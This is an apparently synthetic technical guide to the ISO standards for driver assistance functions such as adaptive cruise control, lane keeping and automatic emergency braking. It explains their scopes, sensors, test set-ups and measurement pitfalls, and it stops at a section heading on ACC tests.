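# ISO standards for driver assistance systems: what they require, how the tests are run and what a pass shows

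## The functions, the sensors and the ISO standard for each

A driver assistance system helps a person drive a car by warning them, braking or steering. Familiar systems keep a gap to the car in front, help the car stay in its lane, warn the driver before a crash, or brake when the driver has not. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes a separate standard for each main function. Each standard sets minimum requirements for the function and describes tests that show whether a car meets them. Carmakers and suppliers design to these standards, and test laboratories run the tests.

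Anyone validating a driver assistance system, or judging whether someone else has, starts by finding out which ISO standard applies. Brand names are little help, because makers use different names for the same function and similar names can refer to different functions. It is safer to classify a function by whether it only warns the driver, acts briefly or acts continuously.

### What each function does

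Forward collision warning alerts the driver but doesn't control the car. It uses the distance to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed and an estimate of whether that vehicle is in the car's path. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Forward vehicle collision warning systems* (ISO 15623, 2013) allows an early alert while the danger is still developing and defines a later one to prompt hard braking or a lane change. Curve speed warning locates the car on its approach to a bend, calculates the highest safe speed for the bend, and alerts the driver if the car is going faster. Under ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Curve speed warning systems (CSWS)* (ISO 11067, 2015), the system has no means of slowing the car.

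Lane keeping assistance steers briefly when the car is about to leave its lane and the driver does not seem to intend it. Using the turn signal, for example, can suppress the steering. The standard for this function is ISO 11270, *Intelligent transport systems — Lane keeping assistance systems (LKAS)* (2014).

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) also acts only briefly, after a longer series of decisions. In ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Forward vehicle collision mitigation systems* (2013), or ISO 22839, the system detects a vehicle ahead, decides whether it is a hazard, warns the driver, estimates whether the driver still has time to respond and, if not, applies the brakes. The system must reduce the speed of the crash but need not prevent it, though a maker may aim to do so. ISO 19237 covers the same steps for pedestrians. Its new edition, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Pedestrian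 detection and collision mitigation systems (PDCMS)* (2026), excludes systems that steer around the pedestrian.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) continuously holds a speed that the driver has set and slows down to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2018), or ISO 15622, calls the equipped car the subject vehicle and the one it follows the target vehicle. It divides systems into two classes. Full speed range systems can follow the target vehicle down to a standstill, and limited speed range systems work only above a minimum speed. The standard does not require either class to react to stationary or slow-moving objects. A full speed range system will try to stop behind a car it is already tracking, but a driver who approaches a stopped queue may have to notice it and brake, or else rely on AEB.

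Lane centring steers all the time, while lane keeping assistance steers only when something is going wrong. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Lane keeping assistance systems (LKAS)*, the planned revision of ISO 11270, says that lane keeping assistance supports manual driving and is not meant to relieve the driver of steering. Lane centring, which is meant to do so, falls under ISO 21717, *Intelligent transport systems — Partially Automated In-Lane Driving Systems (PADS)* (2018), which treats it as an addition to ACC. ISO 21717 has one active state in which the system controls speed and distance and another in which it also steers. It has no state for steering alone, so a car that offered lane centring without cruise control would fit the standard badly.

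The usual scale for classifying these systems has six levels, 0 to 5, and comes from the engineering association SAE International. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart for the general public based on that scale, puts warnings and momentary help such as AEB at Level 0, lane centring or ACC by itself at Level 1, and the two together at Level 2. But SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the scale, leaves AEB and lane keeping assistance outside the taxonomy because neither performs any part of the driving task on a sustained basis. This difference doesn't affect the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and ISO 21717 expressly excludes these levels.

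At Levels 0 to 2 the driver remains responsible. ISO says so in nearly the same words in its documents on lane keeping, lane centring, both kinds of collision mitigation and both kinds of warning. The levels describe roles, not attentiveness. In SAE International's own example, a driver who stops watching the road with ACC engaged still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it. The driver remains responsible for engineering as well as legal reasons, because someone has to deal with whatever these systems leave out. ACC may ignore a stopped car, lane keeping assistance need not cope with roadworks, and AEB may do no more than reduce the severity of a collision.

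### How the car perceives the road

Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object, and the shift in its frequency (the Doppler effect) gives the closing speed directly. Radar works in the dark and in most weather, but it is much worse at detecting shape. A sign gantry, a steel plate in the road and a parked car can all return a strong stationary echo. Designers of radar-based cruise control have long made their systems discard many such echoes so that the car does not brake for a bridge. This probably explains some of ISO's leniency about stationary objects.

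Lidar measures distance in much the same way, using pulses of laser light. Its narrow beams give many separate distance points, which together outline an object's shape. Fog, spray and heavy rain scatter the light. Some early cruise control systems used an infrared lidar with only a few beams, and ISO 15622 still specifies a test target for that kind of sensor.

A camera records brightness and colour without emitting a signal. It is the natural choice for detecting painted lines, traffic signs and brake lights, and the best of the three sensors at telling a pedestrian from a post. A single image doesn't record distance, so the software has to infer it from an object's apparent size, from where the object touches the road, or from a second camera. Darkness, glare or a dirty windscreen make both recognition and distance estimates less reliable. Many cars therefore combine a camera with radar.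 Unlike the other functions here, curve speed warning can work from satellite positioning and a digital map. ISO gives it an "unavailable" state for when the map data or the position is missing.

Driver assistance software has to find lanes and objects in the camera's images. In current cars it does this mostly with machine learning, which means that engineers train the software on examples instead of writing rules. An image enters a neural network as a grid of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the results on. With training, early layers come to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to wheels, legs or the dashes of a lane line. To prepare the training data, people or other software label a large set of road images, drawing a box around each vehicle and a curve along each lane marking. The training program compares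 the network's output with the labels, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this very many times.

In the finished car, the network's weights normally stay fixed until the next software update. For each camera frame, the network outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a score ("pedestrian, 0.83"), and a set of points or curves for the lane edges. Other software drops boxes below a chosen score, links the rest from frame to frame into tracks, matches the tracks with radar echoes, and calculates distance and closing speed. The system then uses these results to decide whether to warn, brake or steer.

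If the threshold score is high, the system misses some real pedestrians, and if it is low, the system mistakes some shadows and posters for pedestrians and produces false activations, which are warnings or braking without a real hazard. An inspector can't look up the network's rule for what counts as a pedestrian, because nobody wrote one, so the system has to be judged by testing it in many situations.

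ISO deliberately includes little about sensors in its function standards. The introductions to the documents on ACC, lane keeping and lane centring exclude specific requirements for the sensors and their performance, and ISO 22839 leaves the choice of implementation to designers wherever possible. The same test can therefore be used for a car with radar and a car with cameras, but it examines perception only through how the whole car behaves during the test. Parts of the standards are also dated. ISO 15622 has separate clauses on test targets for infrared lidar and for radar, but its contents list shows no such clause for cameras.

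### Time gap and time to collision

Time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the subject vehicle's speed, regardless of how fast the vehicle ahead is moving. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 50 metres behind another, has a time gap of 50 ÷ 25 = 2 seconds.

Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to the target divided by the closing speed. If the subject vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, it closes at 10 metres per second and the TTC is 50 ÷ 10 = 5 seconds. If both vehicles were travelling at 25 metres per second, the time gap would still be 2 seconds, but the distance would not shrink and the TTC would be undefined. ACC therefore uses a time gap, which describes steady following, while warning and braking systems need a measure of how soon a collision would occur.

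TTC assumes that the closing speed stays constant, but it changes when the driver ahead brakes hard. ISO therefore also defines an enhanced time to collision, which holds the relative acceleration constant instead. With a distance *x*, a closing speed *v* and a closing acceleration *a*, it is the time *t* at which *x* = *vt* + ½*at*². At the same 50 metres and 10 metres per second, if the target vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared while the subject vehicle holds its speed, the time to collision drops from 5 seconds to about 3.1. A warning system that used only plain TTC would overestimate the time left by nearly two seconds.

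### Choosing the standard

The table gives the position in late 2026. The last column follows the wording of each document's own scope or introduction.

| Function | Standard | Current edition | Status in late 2026 | Roads covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | ISO 15622 | Third, 2018 | Published; fourth edition at draft stage | Highways closed to pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles |
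| Lane centring with ACC | ISO 21717 | First, 2018 | Published; second edition at draft stage | Roads closed to pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles |
| Lane keeping assistance | ISO 11270 | First, 2014 | Published; revision registered | Highways and equivalent roads, without roadworks |
| Forward collision warning | ISO 15623 | Second, 2013 | Published; marked for revision on 3 November 2026 | Curve radii over 125 m; no road class named |
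| AEB for vehicles ahead | ISO 22839 | First, 2013 | Published; confirmed in 2024 | Public and non-public roads; not off-road |
| AEB for pedestrians | ISO 19237 | 2026, replacing 2017 | Published 21 October 2026 | No road class named; not off-road |
| Curve speed warning | ISO 11067 | First, 2015 | Published; review closed 5 March 2026, no outcome listed | No road class named |

ISO gives every project a numerical stage code that shows its status. Code 20.00 means that ISO has registered a new project, 40.20 means that members are voting on a draft, and 60.60 means that the standard has been published. For older documents, 90.60 means that a periodic review has closed, 90.92 means that the standard will be revised, and 90.93 means that the text will stay as it is.

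The draft fourth edition of the cruise control standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2026), went to a twelve-week ballot on 12 May 2026. The German public enquiry on it ran until 4 August, and the one on ISO's lane centring draft ended on 3 August. Until ISO publishes the new editions, testing should follow the 2018 texts. The revision of ISO 11270 is further off but, judging by its abstract, will change more. ISO proposes to widen the scope from highways to all paved roads, and to cover road edges as well as lane markings. The published scope doesn't cover a system's reaction to a road edge such as a grass verge.

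Sellers' catalogues do not always agree with ISO's on a standard's status, and ISO's is the one to trust. BSI's shop page lists ISO 22839 as current but under review, while ISO's catalogue shows that it was confirmed in 2024. Confirmation means only that the members saw no need to change the text. ISO marked the 2013 edition of ISO 15623 for revision only in November 2026, and the replacement is still only a registered project. Four of the seven documents date from 2013 to 2015, when deep neural networks were only beginning to reach production cars.

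The standards also refer to one another, which can mislead a buyer. ISO 21717 contains almost no requirements for speed control and refers to ISO 15622 instead. That reference is undated, which under ISO's rules means the latest edition applies, so the fourth edition of ISO 15622 will change what a lane centring system must do on the day it is published. ISO 22839 refers to ISO 22179, a former standard for full speed range cruise control that ISO merged into ISO 15622 in 2018.

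Which standards apply depends on the type of vehicle as well as the function. For example, a delivery van might have ACC with lane centring, and AEB for both vehicles and pedestrians. ISO 21717 covers the ACC with lane centring, since it applies to commercial vehicles, and it also requires the system to meet ISO 15622. If the system works below 5 metres per second, it must meet the requirements for full speed range ACC. ISO 22839 covers the AEB for vehicles, since it excludes only single-track vehicles and trucks with two or three trailers. But ISO 19237 doesn't cover the van's pedestrian AEB, because it applies only to light passenger vehicles. The maker can still use the tests in ISO 19237 but cannot claim that the van conforms to it.

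### How the documents are built

These standards are organized in similar ways. After the scope and definitions, they usually list the system's states. For ACC these are off, stand-by and active, with a hold state at standstill for full-range systems. Testers need to know the states because a system isn't at fault if it doesn't react in stand-by. The standards then define the minimum functionality, sometimes in little detail. For lane keeping assistance, ISO defines it only as passing the test procedure at the end of the document.

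The next clauses limit what the system may do to the car. A lane keeping system, for example, may not cause more than 3 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, so that the driver can still overpower or correct it. The clauses on the driver interface cover switches, displays and override. Turning the steering wheel must always override the lane keeping action. The clauses on failure reactions specify how the system must respond to a fault, which includes at least informing the driver. The document ends with test methods, which typically specify the weather, road surface and test target (the reflector, soft dummy car or dummy person that stands in for a real road user) before the manoeuvres.

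The ISO standards for lane keeping and lane centring count only a mechanical or electronic malfunction with a lasting loss of performance as a failure. Bad weather, worn lane markings and a temporarily blinded sensor do not qualify, so the clause on failure reactions does not apply when a camera loses the lane in low sun. Other documents cover such cases, chiefly ISO 21448, which deals with systems that are unsafe even though nothing is broken.

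ISO/TC 204, the committee on intelligent transport systems, prepared all seven function standards. Its Working Group 14, on driving automation and active safety, is responsible for the ACC draft. ISO/TC 22, the committee on road vehicles, is responsible for ISO 21448, its companion on artificial intelligence, ISO/PAS 8800, and the specifications for dummy cars and pedestrians. A complete test plan needs documents from both committees, and their terms do not always match.

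### What conformity is worth in law

ISO standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them binding. ISO cannot force carmakers to follow them, and it does not inspect cars.

ISO standards commonly become binding through a contract. A carmaker buying a camera system writes into the purchase agreement that the finished function must meet ISO 11270:2014, and the supplier is then obliged to deliver that. National standards bodies also reissue ISO texts under their own numbers. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems — Forward vehicle collision warning systems* (2013) is the British edition of ISO 15623, but adoption as a British Standard does not make the text law. BSI also warns in its foreword that the publication does not claim to contain everything a contract needs. The same caution applies to ISO 11270, which lets the manufacturer decide whether the system must detect one lane marking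 or both, and allows a wider speed range than the minimum of 20 to 30 metres per second. An agreement that cites only the standard's number leaves those choices to the supplier and does not specify how well the sensor itself must perform. The agreement should also name the edition.

Type approval is a government authority's approval of a vehicle model before sale, based on tests set in law. Where the law requires it, a maker cannot sell the model without it. The United States has no such step; makers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government can check afterwards. Conformity with an ISO standard, by contrast, does not require an authority's approval. The maker can test and declare it alone, or pay a laboratory to do so. An ISO standard can refer to type-approval rules, as ISO 15622 does to UN Regulation No. 13-H, which governs the approval of passenger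 car brakes. But the requirements and test speeds can differ, so a report showing that a car meets the ISO standard does not get it approved, and an approval certificate does not show that the car would pass the ISO tests.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether it is good enough, here safe enough, for how people will use it. Verification has a definite answer once the specification is clear, but validation depends on roads, weather, traffic and drivers that no specification lists completely.

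ISO uses "verification" and "validation" inconsistently. The title of ISO 22839 contains the phrase "verification requirements", and its scope mentions criteria to verify that a system meets the document, but the clause containing the tests has the heading "Validation methods". By the engineers' definition, those tests and the tests in the other six standards are verification.

An ACC system that does not slow for stationary cars can pass every test in ISO 15622, because the standard does not require it to slow for them, and a verification report that records the pass will be correct. Validating the same car means finding out how often its drivers meet a stopped queue with ACC engaged, whether they know that the system may not slow for it, how quickly they take over, and what the AEB can do at that speed if they don't.

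## Preparing the track, the targets and the measurements

Before the first run, the laboratory has to specify the track, the weather limits, the object ahead of the car and the instruments, because any of these can change the result even when the system stays the same. Each function standard sets its own values for some of them. ISO 22733-1, *Test method to evaluate the performance of autonomous emergency braking systems* (2022), which covers AEB tests against a car ahead, shows how detailed these values can be. It also relies on ISO 15037-1, which gives the general conditions for vehicle dynamics tests, so a laboratory needs both.

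### The track and the weather

ISO 22733-1 requires a paved, uniform and dry surface with no visible moisture, a steady slope of no more than 1% and a peak braking coefficient of at least 0.9. The coefficient measures grip, based on the greatest deceleration of a rolling reference tyre at 64.4 km/h.

The track's grip strongly affects the test result. A friction coefficient of 0.9 lets a car brake at roughly 0.9 times gravity, or 8.8 metres per second squared, and stop from 50 km/h in about 11 metres. With a coefficient of 0.7, a car that began braking at the same point would still be travelling at about 24 km/h after those 11 metres. The AEB would have reacted identically in both runs, but the second would be recorded as a collision.

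Large cracks, dips, manhole covers and reflective studs can give stray sensor readings, so ISO bars them within 3 metres either side of the planned path and for 30 metres beyond the end of the test. ISO also bars lane lines parallel to the path within the same 3 metres, and any line that crosses the path where the testers expect the car to brake. These rules make runs easier to compare, but they also mean that the car is tested with a single vehicle on bare asphalt and no marked lane, a situation drivers rarely encounter.

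The air temperature must be between 0 and 45 °C and the track surface between 10 and 50 °C, with no rain or snow falling. On a clear winter day at 3 °C, the air is warm enough but the track surface probably is not. A draft of the same standard, ISO's *Test method to evaluate the performance of autonomous emergency braking systems* (2020), expressly excluded other weather, more complex scenarios and the ability to avoid unwanted braking. The introduction to the 2022 version drops that list and limits the method to "defined test scenario only".

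Cameras also need consistent light. The *Test Protocol for Basic Driving Assistance* (2026) from ASEAN NCAP, which rates new cars in Southeast Asia, requires at least 2,000 lux for daytime tests, about the light of a dull, overcast day. It doesn't allow driving parallel to direct sunlight, so the camera doesn't face a low sun. Night tests with pedestrians need separate lighting rules.

ISO 15623 defines horizontal visibility as the distance at which a parallel beam of white light, with a colour temperature of 2,700 kelvin, falls to 5% of its original illuminance. Meteorologists use much the same definition. The light has the colour of an incandescent bulb, and 5% is roughly the contrast at which a dark object disappears against the horizon.

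If the visibility is *V*, the share of light that remains after a distance *x* is 0.05 raised to the power *x*/*V*. A lidar pulse travels out and back, so only 5% of its light remains if the target is at half the visibility distance, assuming that fog weakens infrared as much as visible light. This definition describes only how clear the air is, so visibility can be excellent on a moonless night. ISO 22733-1 sets a limit for horizontal visibility, which testers need to look up in the full text.

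### Reflectors for lidar and radar

The older standards for ACC and collision warning specify a test target by how strongly it reflects. For lidar, they use a reflection coefficient, which ISO defines as the intensity the target reflects towards the receiver, in watts per steradian (a unit of solid angle), divided by the irradiance reaching the target, in watts per square metre. The coefficient is in square metres per steradian.

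For radar, the measure of a target's reflectivity is its radar cross section. This is 4π times the power that the target scatters per unit of solid angle in a given direction, divided by the power per unit area that arrives at the target. The result is the area of an imaginary object that would catch the wave, scatter it evenly in all directions and return an equally strong echo. Engineers usually give it in decibels relative to one square metre (dBm²), so 10 dBm² is 10 square metres and 30 dBm² is 1,000 square metres.

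This area can be very different from the object's size. The usual radar reflector is a corner made of three triangular metal plates at right angles, which sends a wave back the way it came. If the edges where the plates meet have length *a* and the wavelength is λ, its radar cross section is 4π*a*⁴/(3λ²). At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres, so a corner with edges of only 8 centimetres has a cross section of more than 10 square metres. Small errors in making the reflector have a large effect because the cross section grows with the fourth power of *a*, and edges 5% too long increase it by over 20%.

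ISO 15622 defines two test targets of different strengths for each sensor. Target A represents at least 95% of the vehicles on motorways. Target B is harder to detect, and represents a dirty car with no retroreflector (the part of a rear lamp that returns light to its source) for lidar and a motorcycle for radar.

Both quantities describe the strength of an echo, but a camera system recognises objects by their appearance, and a metal corner reflector on a stand does not look like a vehicle. A car whose ACC requires the camera to confirm each radar echo could ignore the reflector and fail the test, even though it would follow a real car correctly. Such a system needs a target that looks like a vehicle, and the test report should state which target the laboratory used.

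### Soft dummy cars

The ISO 19206 series specifies targets that all three sensors should detect as they would real road users and that a car can hit safely. Part 1 covers the rear end of a car, Part 2 pedestrians and Part 4 cyclists. Part 3, ISO's *Test devices for target vehicles, vulnerable road users and other objects* (2021), covers a target representing a whole car, which sensors can recognise from any direction. This target is a soft body on a carrier, often a low robotic platform that drives itself.

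A collision with the target at a closing speed of 60 km/h should do no more than cosmetic damage to the subject vehicle. As a guideline, two people should be able to rebuild the target in less than 15 minutes, and it should still meet its requirements after at least 50 such collisions, so a careful laboratory counts them.

ISO describes the target's overall appearance mostly in words but sets numerical limits on its movement. The visual difference from a real small or medium-sized car should be "as small as possible". The target needs round wheels of realistic size, rear lamps, reflectors and a number plate, and its windows should seem transparent. Working brake lights are optional, so a system that uses them to anticipate braking may not get that cue. In a side wind of up to 5 metres per second, the surface should not flutter by more than 10 millimetres, and the body should not distort by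 more than 25 millimetres. Flutter can also disturb a radar, because a moving panel shifts the frequency of the echo.

The radar requirements are numerical. Zeits, Nagy and colleagues (2025), in *Passenger Vehicle Surrogate Test Target Radar Return Repeatability*, a study for the US road safety regulator, set them out and applied them to a widely used target, the DRI Soft Car 360. There are three checks:

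- A radar approaches the target from behind, from 100 metres to 5. Beyond 40 metres, the radar cross section should be between 10 and 30 dBm². At a shorter distance *D*, the middle of the band drops from 20 to 20 − 0.013(40 − *D*)² dBm², which is about 4 dBm² at 5 metres. At least 92% of the readings must fall within the band.
- The radar circles the target at 30 metres. The limits change with the angle and are highest side-on, and at least 95% of the readings must fall within them.
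- Software calculates where on the target the echoes came from. The outer surface should return 86 to 95% of the power and the interior 2 to 14%, with no more than 4% from elsewhere.

The team mounted two production radars on a robotic cart and repeated each scan at three heights, because waves that bounce off the road can cancel part of the direct echo at some distances. They first calibrated the radars on metal corners of known cross section. Over five days they completed 15 sets of scans. The two radars gave 30 results for the approach from behind, and 29 met the limit. In the other, only 85% of the readings were in the band. Every circular scan passed. In the third check, one radar measured slightly too much power coming from the outer surface in 7 of the 15 sets, and stray echoes exceeded their limit three times.

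The metal corners had given steady readings, so Zeits and colleagues attributed the variation to the soft car itself. Wind may have contributed, as gusts during the testing period reached 40 miles per hour (18 metres per second), more than three times the side-wind speed at which ISO limits the target's flutter.

The team also scanned nine real vehicles. The five passenger vehicles, from a small hatchback to a pickup truck, all stayed within the band for the approach from behind, so ISO's limits describe real cars. But the band is 20 decibels wide, a factor of 100 in power, so a target that fits it has an echo like a passenger vehicle's but may not match any particular one. Only the hatchback met all three checks. For a school bus, 39% of one radar's readings and 51% of the other's fell within the band from behind. A pass against the soft car is therefore fair evidence of how a radar will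 respond to a small car, but poor evidence of how it will respond to a bus or a lorry.

The study covered only one target and only its radar echo, so it doesn't show how realistic the soft car looks to a camera. ISO's own table of dimensions gives some reason for doubt, because a typical DRI target is 1,829 millimetres wide across the mirrors and the narrowest real car in the sample was 1,930. The reference cars are also ageing, because ISO recommended models built within five years of the document's publication in 2021. ISO began a periodic review of the document in April 2026.

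The manufacturer of a target must supply a certificate listing the sensor types the target suits. A target for radar tests alone does not have to meet the optical requirements, so a buyer with a camera-based car needs to check the certificate. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, also has the laboratory check the target at the start of each test series. The target only has to keep its properties up to 40 °C, although ISO 22733-1 allows tests at up to 45 °C.

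### Robots, positioning and data

Human drivers can't easily repeat an approach to within a few centimetres, so laboratories use robots. A steering robot is a motor that turns the steering wheel so that the car follows a programmed path. A braking robot presses the brake pedal with a set force or by a set distance in tests where the driver is supposed to brake. The carrier under the soft car follows its own program, timed to the subject vehicle.

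Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by metres. Differential positioning corrects most of this error. A fixed receiver at a known point calculates the error in the satellite signals and radios the correction to both vehicles. An inertial unit, made up of accelerometers and gyroscopes, tracks movement between satellite fixes. ISO 22733-1 requires at least 100 samples per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 80 km/h moves 22 centimetres between samples.

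The table compares the instrument accuracy that ISO requires with how closely the target must hold its course. A test procedure can set stricter limits for the target.

| Quantity | Instrument accuracy (ISO 22733-1) | Target's motion (ISO 19206-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.1 km/h | Within 1 km/h |
| Sideways position | 0.03 m | Within 0.1 m of the planned path |
| Yaw rate (how fast the vehicle turns about its vertical axis) | 0.1° per second | Within 1° per second on a straight path |
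| Lengthwise acceleration | 0.1 m/s² | Able to brake at 6 m/s² or more |
| Steering wheel speed | 1° per second | Not applicable |

Processing the data can also introduce errors. ISO requires testers to leave position and speed unfiltered, but to smooth acceleration and yaw rate with a 12-pole Butterworth filter that removes vibration above 10 hertz. The filter must be "phaseless", meaning that it doesn't shift the signal in time. An ordinary filter of the same kind would delay the signal by about 0.12 seconds, so at a closing speed of 50 km/h, the AEB would seem to have braked 1.7 metres later than it did.

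The start of braking also needs a definition, because deceleration builds up gradually. The analyst finds where the filtered deceleration exceeds 1 metre per second squared, which confirms that the car braked, and then takes the earlier point where it first passed 0.3 as the start. For a warning, the analyst finds the start of the sound in an audio or video recording.

### Valid runs and sloppy ones

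A run is invalid if the vehicles were not doing what the test called for when the system had to react. ISO 22733-1 sets out validity criteria in a separate clause, and its full text gives the exact limits. The criteria apply from the moment the time to collision (TTC) is 4 seconds or, if the target is going to brake, from the moment it starts braking. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary target is about 56 metres away when the TTC is 4 seconds.

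Small speed errors can change a test result because the distance needed to remove the closing speed grows with the square of that speed. Suppose the subject vehicle approaches at 50 km/h and the target should be moving at 20 km/h. If the target is 1 km/h too slow, which the carrier's tolerance allows, the closing speed rises from 30 to 31 km/h. The distance needed then increases by about 7%, which can turn a near miss into a light contact.

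Sideways errors are harder to spot because two vehicles contribute to them. The ISO offset is the sideways distance between the centre of the subject vehicle's front and the centre of the target's rear. If each vehicle is 10 centimetres off its path in opposite directions, the offset is 20 centimetres, and a system that brakes only for objects directly in its path may react late. Jerky steering can have a similar effect, since many AEB systems hold off braking when the driver seems to be steering around the obstacle.

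Timing errors can make a car's sensors look faulty. If the target's clock is 0.1 seconds out and the target is moving at 20 km/h, the recorded gap is wrong by 56 centimetres throughout the run, so the car seems to misjudge distance by that amount every time. To prevent this, ISO requires the car's and the target's records to use a common satellite time stamp.

Zeits and colleagues had to scan all nine real vehicles again because of a wrong software setting. They thought they had finished when they found that the software had saved only the echoes from within 2 metres of each vehicle's centre. The soft car, at 3.95 metres long, just fitted within that range, but every real vehicle was longer than 4 metres.

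A laboratory should use the speed, position and steering records to decide whether a run was valid before it checks whether the car passed. If it looks for set-up errors only after a failure, it will discard some failures caused by those errors but keep every pass caused by them. The test report should therefore list the discarded runs and the reason for each.

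## Testing adaptive cruise control (ISO 15622)

Many times a second, an ACC system takes in the distance to the vehicles ahead, the car's motion and the driver's commands, works out a suitable speed, and sends commands to the engine and brakes. Under ISO's basic rule, the car either keeps its gap to the vehicle ahead or holds the set speed, whichever gives the lower speed. The system switches between the two automatically, so the car speeds up again when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane.

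The 2018 edition splits the limited speed range class into two types, one for cars with a manual clutch and one for cars without. Full speed range systems form a single type, which needs no manual clutch. All three types must be able to apply the brakes. The first edition of ISO 15622, *Transport information and control systems* (2002), made this optional.

If a limited-range car drops below its minimum speed, the system must not accelerate it again and may switch to stand-by. China's standard GB/T 20608, *Intelligent transportation systems* (National Standardization Administration, 2006), closely follows ISO's first edition and requires this minimum to be at least 5 metres per second. A full-range system must enter its hold state within 3 seconds of stopping and keep the car stationary with the brakes. ISO lifted its ban on automatic restarts from hold in 2018, though the standard's scope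 still describes a driver asking the system to resume. A tester has to find out whether a particular car restarts automatically or waits for the driver.

### Gaps and braking limits

The shortest time gap a driver can select must be at least 0.8 seconds, down from 1 second in the first edition. Above 8 metres per second, the system must also offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. These values apply to steady following. When another car cuts in, the gap may temporarily fall below the minimum. The system must then restore it, but the clause that requires this sets no deadline. At very low speeds, a fixed minimum distance applies, because a time gap alone would leave almost no space between the cars.

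ISO also limits how sharply ACC may change the car's speed. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre, 2019) gives the 2018 edition's limits on acceleration and deceleration. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Nalic, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the same deceleration limits from ISO 22179, the former full-range standard, and adds its limits on jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up. ISO made "minor changes" when it merged ISO 22179 into ISO 15622, so a laboratory should check the jerk values against the full text of the 2018 edition.

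| Limit | ISO, low speed | ISO, high speed | China (2006), all speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| Jerk when braking | 5 m/s³ | 2.5 m/s³ | 2.5 m/s³ |
| Acceleration | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |

For deceleration and jerk, low speed means below 5 metres per second and high speed means above 20. The deceleration limits apply to an average over 2 seconds, so a brief peak above them is not a breach.

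These are all upper limits, so a system that never braked harder than 2 metres per second squared would stay within them. A dry test track allows braking at about 8.8 metres per second squared, but at motorway speed ACC may use only about 40% of that. ISO requires the owner's manual to state clearly how hard the system can brake.

### The four tests

The first edition had three tests, for detection range, target discrimination and curves. ISO added the automatic stop test in 2018. The National Standardization Administration requires testing on flat, dry asphalt or concrete, at 0 to 40 °C and with horizontal visibility above 1 kilometre.

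#### Automatic stop

This test applies only to full speed range systems. The subject vehicle follows a target vehicle at a steady gap. The target vehicle then brakes gently from a speed below 10 metres per second to a standstill, at a rate that the full standard sets. The subject vehicle passes if it stops behind the target vehicle under ACC control.

The gap setting makes a large difference. At 10 metres per second, a 0.8-second gap is 8 metres. Tordeux and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.5 to 1 second for the delay in an ACC system. A car that copied the target vehicle's braking exactly, but half a second late, would use up 5 of those 8 metres. With a one-second delay it would need 10 metres, so it would have to brake harder than the target vehicle to avoid hitting it. At a 2.2-second setting it would have 22 metres and hardly any difficulty. The test report should therefore give the setting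 as well as the result.

#### Target acquisition range

The second test checks how far ahead, and how close, the system can detect a vehicle. The formulas in ISO's first edition divide the road ahead into zones:

- The outer limit is the longest time gap at the highest set speed, multiplied by that speed. With 2.2 seconds and 30 metres per second, it is 66 metres.
- The next limit is the shortest time gap multiplied by the minimum operating speed. With 1 second and 5 metres per second, it is 5 metres. Between this limit and the outer one, the system must measure the distance to the vehicle.
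- The innermost limit is 2 metres or a quarter of a second's travel at the minimum operating speed, whichever is greater. Between this and the 5-metre limit, the system only has to notice the vehicle, and must then open the gap or stop accelerating. Any closer, it need not detect anything.

Testers place a reflector at the distances that bound these zones, and the system passes if it responds as each zone requires. The 2018 edition keeps the same distances. The outer limit depends on what a car needs to follow another vehicle, and it is much shorter than the distance the car needs to stop.

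#### Target discrimination

If there are several vehicles ahead, the system must follow the one in its own lane. In the test, two similar vehicles drive side by side in adjacent lanes at the same speed, and the subject vehicle follows one of them. The vehicle it is following then accelerates. The subject vehicle passes the test if it also speeds up and overtakes the vehicle in the next lane while still under ACC control, which a system tracking the wrong vehicle will not do.

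Both vehicles are moving throughout, so a pass is no evidence that the system can tell a stopped car from a road sign.

#### Curve capability

On a bend, the vehicle that the system should follow is not straight ahead. In the test, the target vehicle drives round a curve of constant radius with the subject vehicle following, then slows down. The subject vehicle must start to slow before the gap shrinks below the limit set in the full text of the standard.

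The test speed is √(*aR*), where *a* is the sideways acceleration that drivers normally accept and *R* is the radius of the curve. The standard's first edition sorted systems into classes by the tightest curve they could handle, with a further class for systems with no claimed ability in curves. The last two columns of this table show where the target vehicle would be at a time gap of 2.2 seconds if both vehicles keep to the same circle.

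| Class (2002) | Curve radius | Sideways acceleration | Speed | Angle from straight ahead | Sideways distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 500 m | 2.0 m/s² | 31.6 m/s (114 km/h) | 4.0° | 4.8 m |
| III | 250 m | 2.3 m/s² | 24.0 m/s (86 km/h) | 6.0° | 5.5 m |
| IV | 125 m | 2.3 m/s² | 17.0 m/s (61 km/h) | 8.5° | 5.5 m |

In every class, the target vehicle is more than a lane's width to one side of where the subject vehicle is pointing. The system has to estimate the curve, usually from the steering angle, the yaw rate or the lane markings, and search along it, because looking straight ahead would pick out a vehicle in the wrong lane, or none. ISO dropped the classes in 2018, so "class III" in an older report has no equivalent in the current edition.

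#### Several ACC cars in a row

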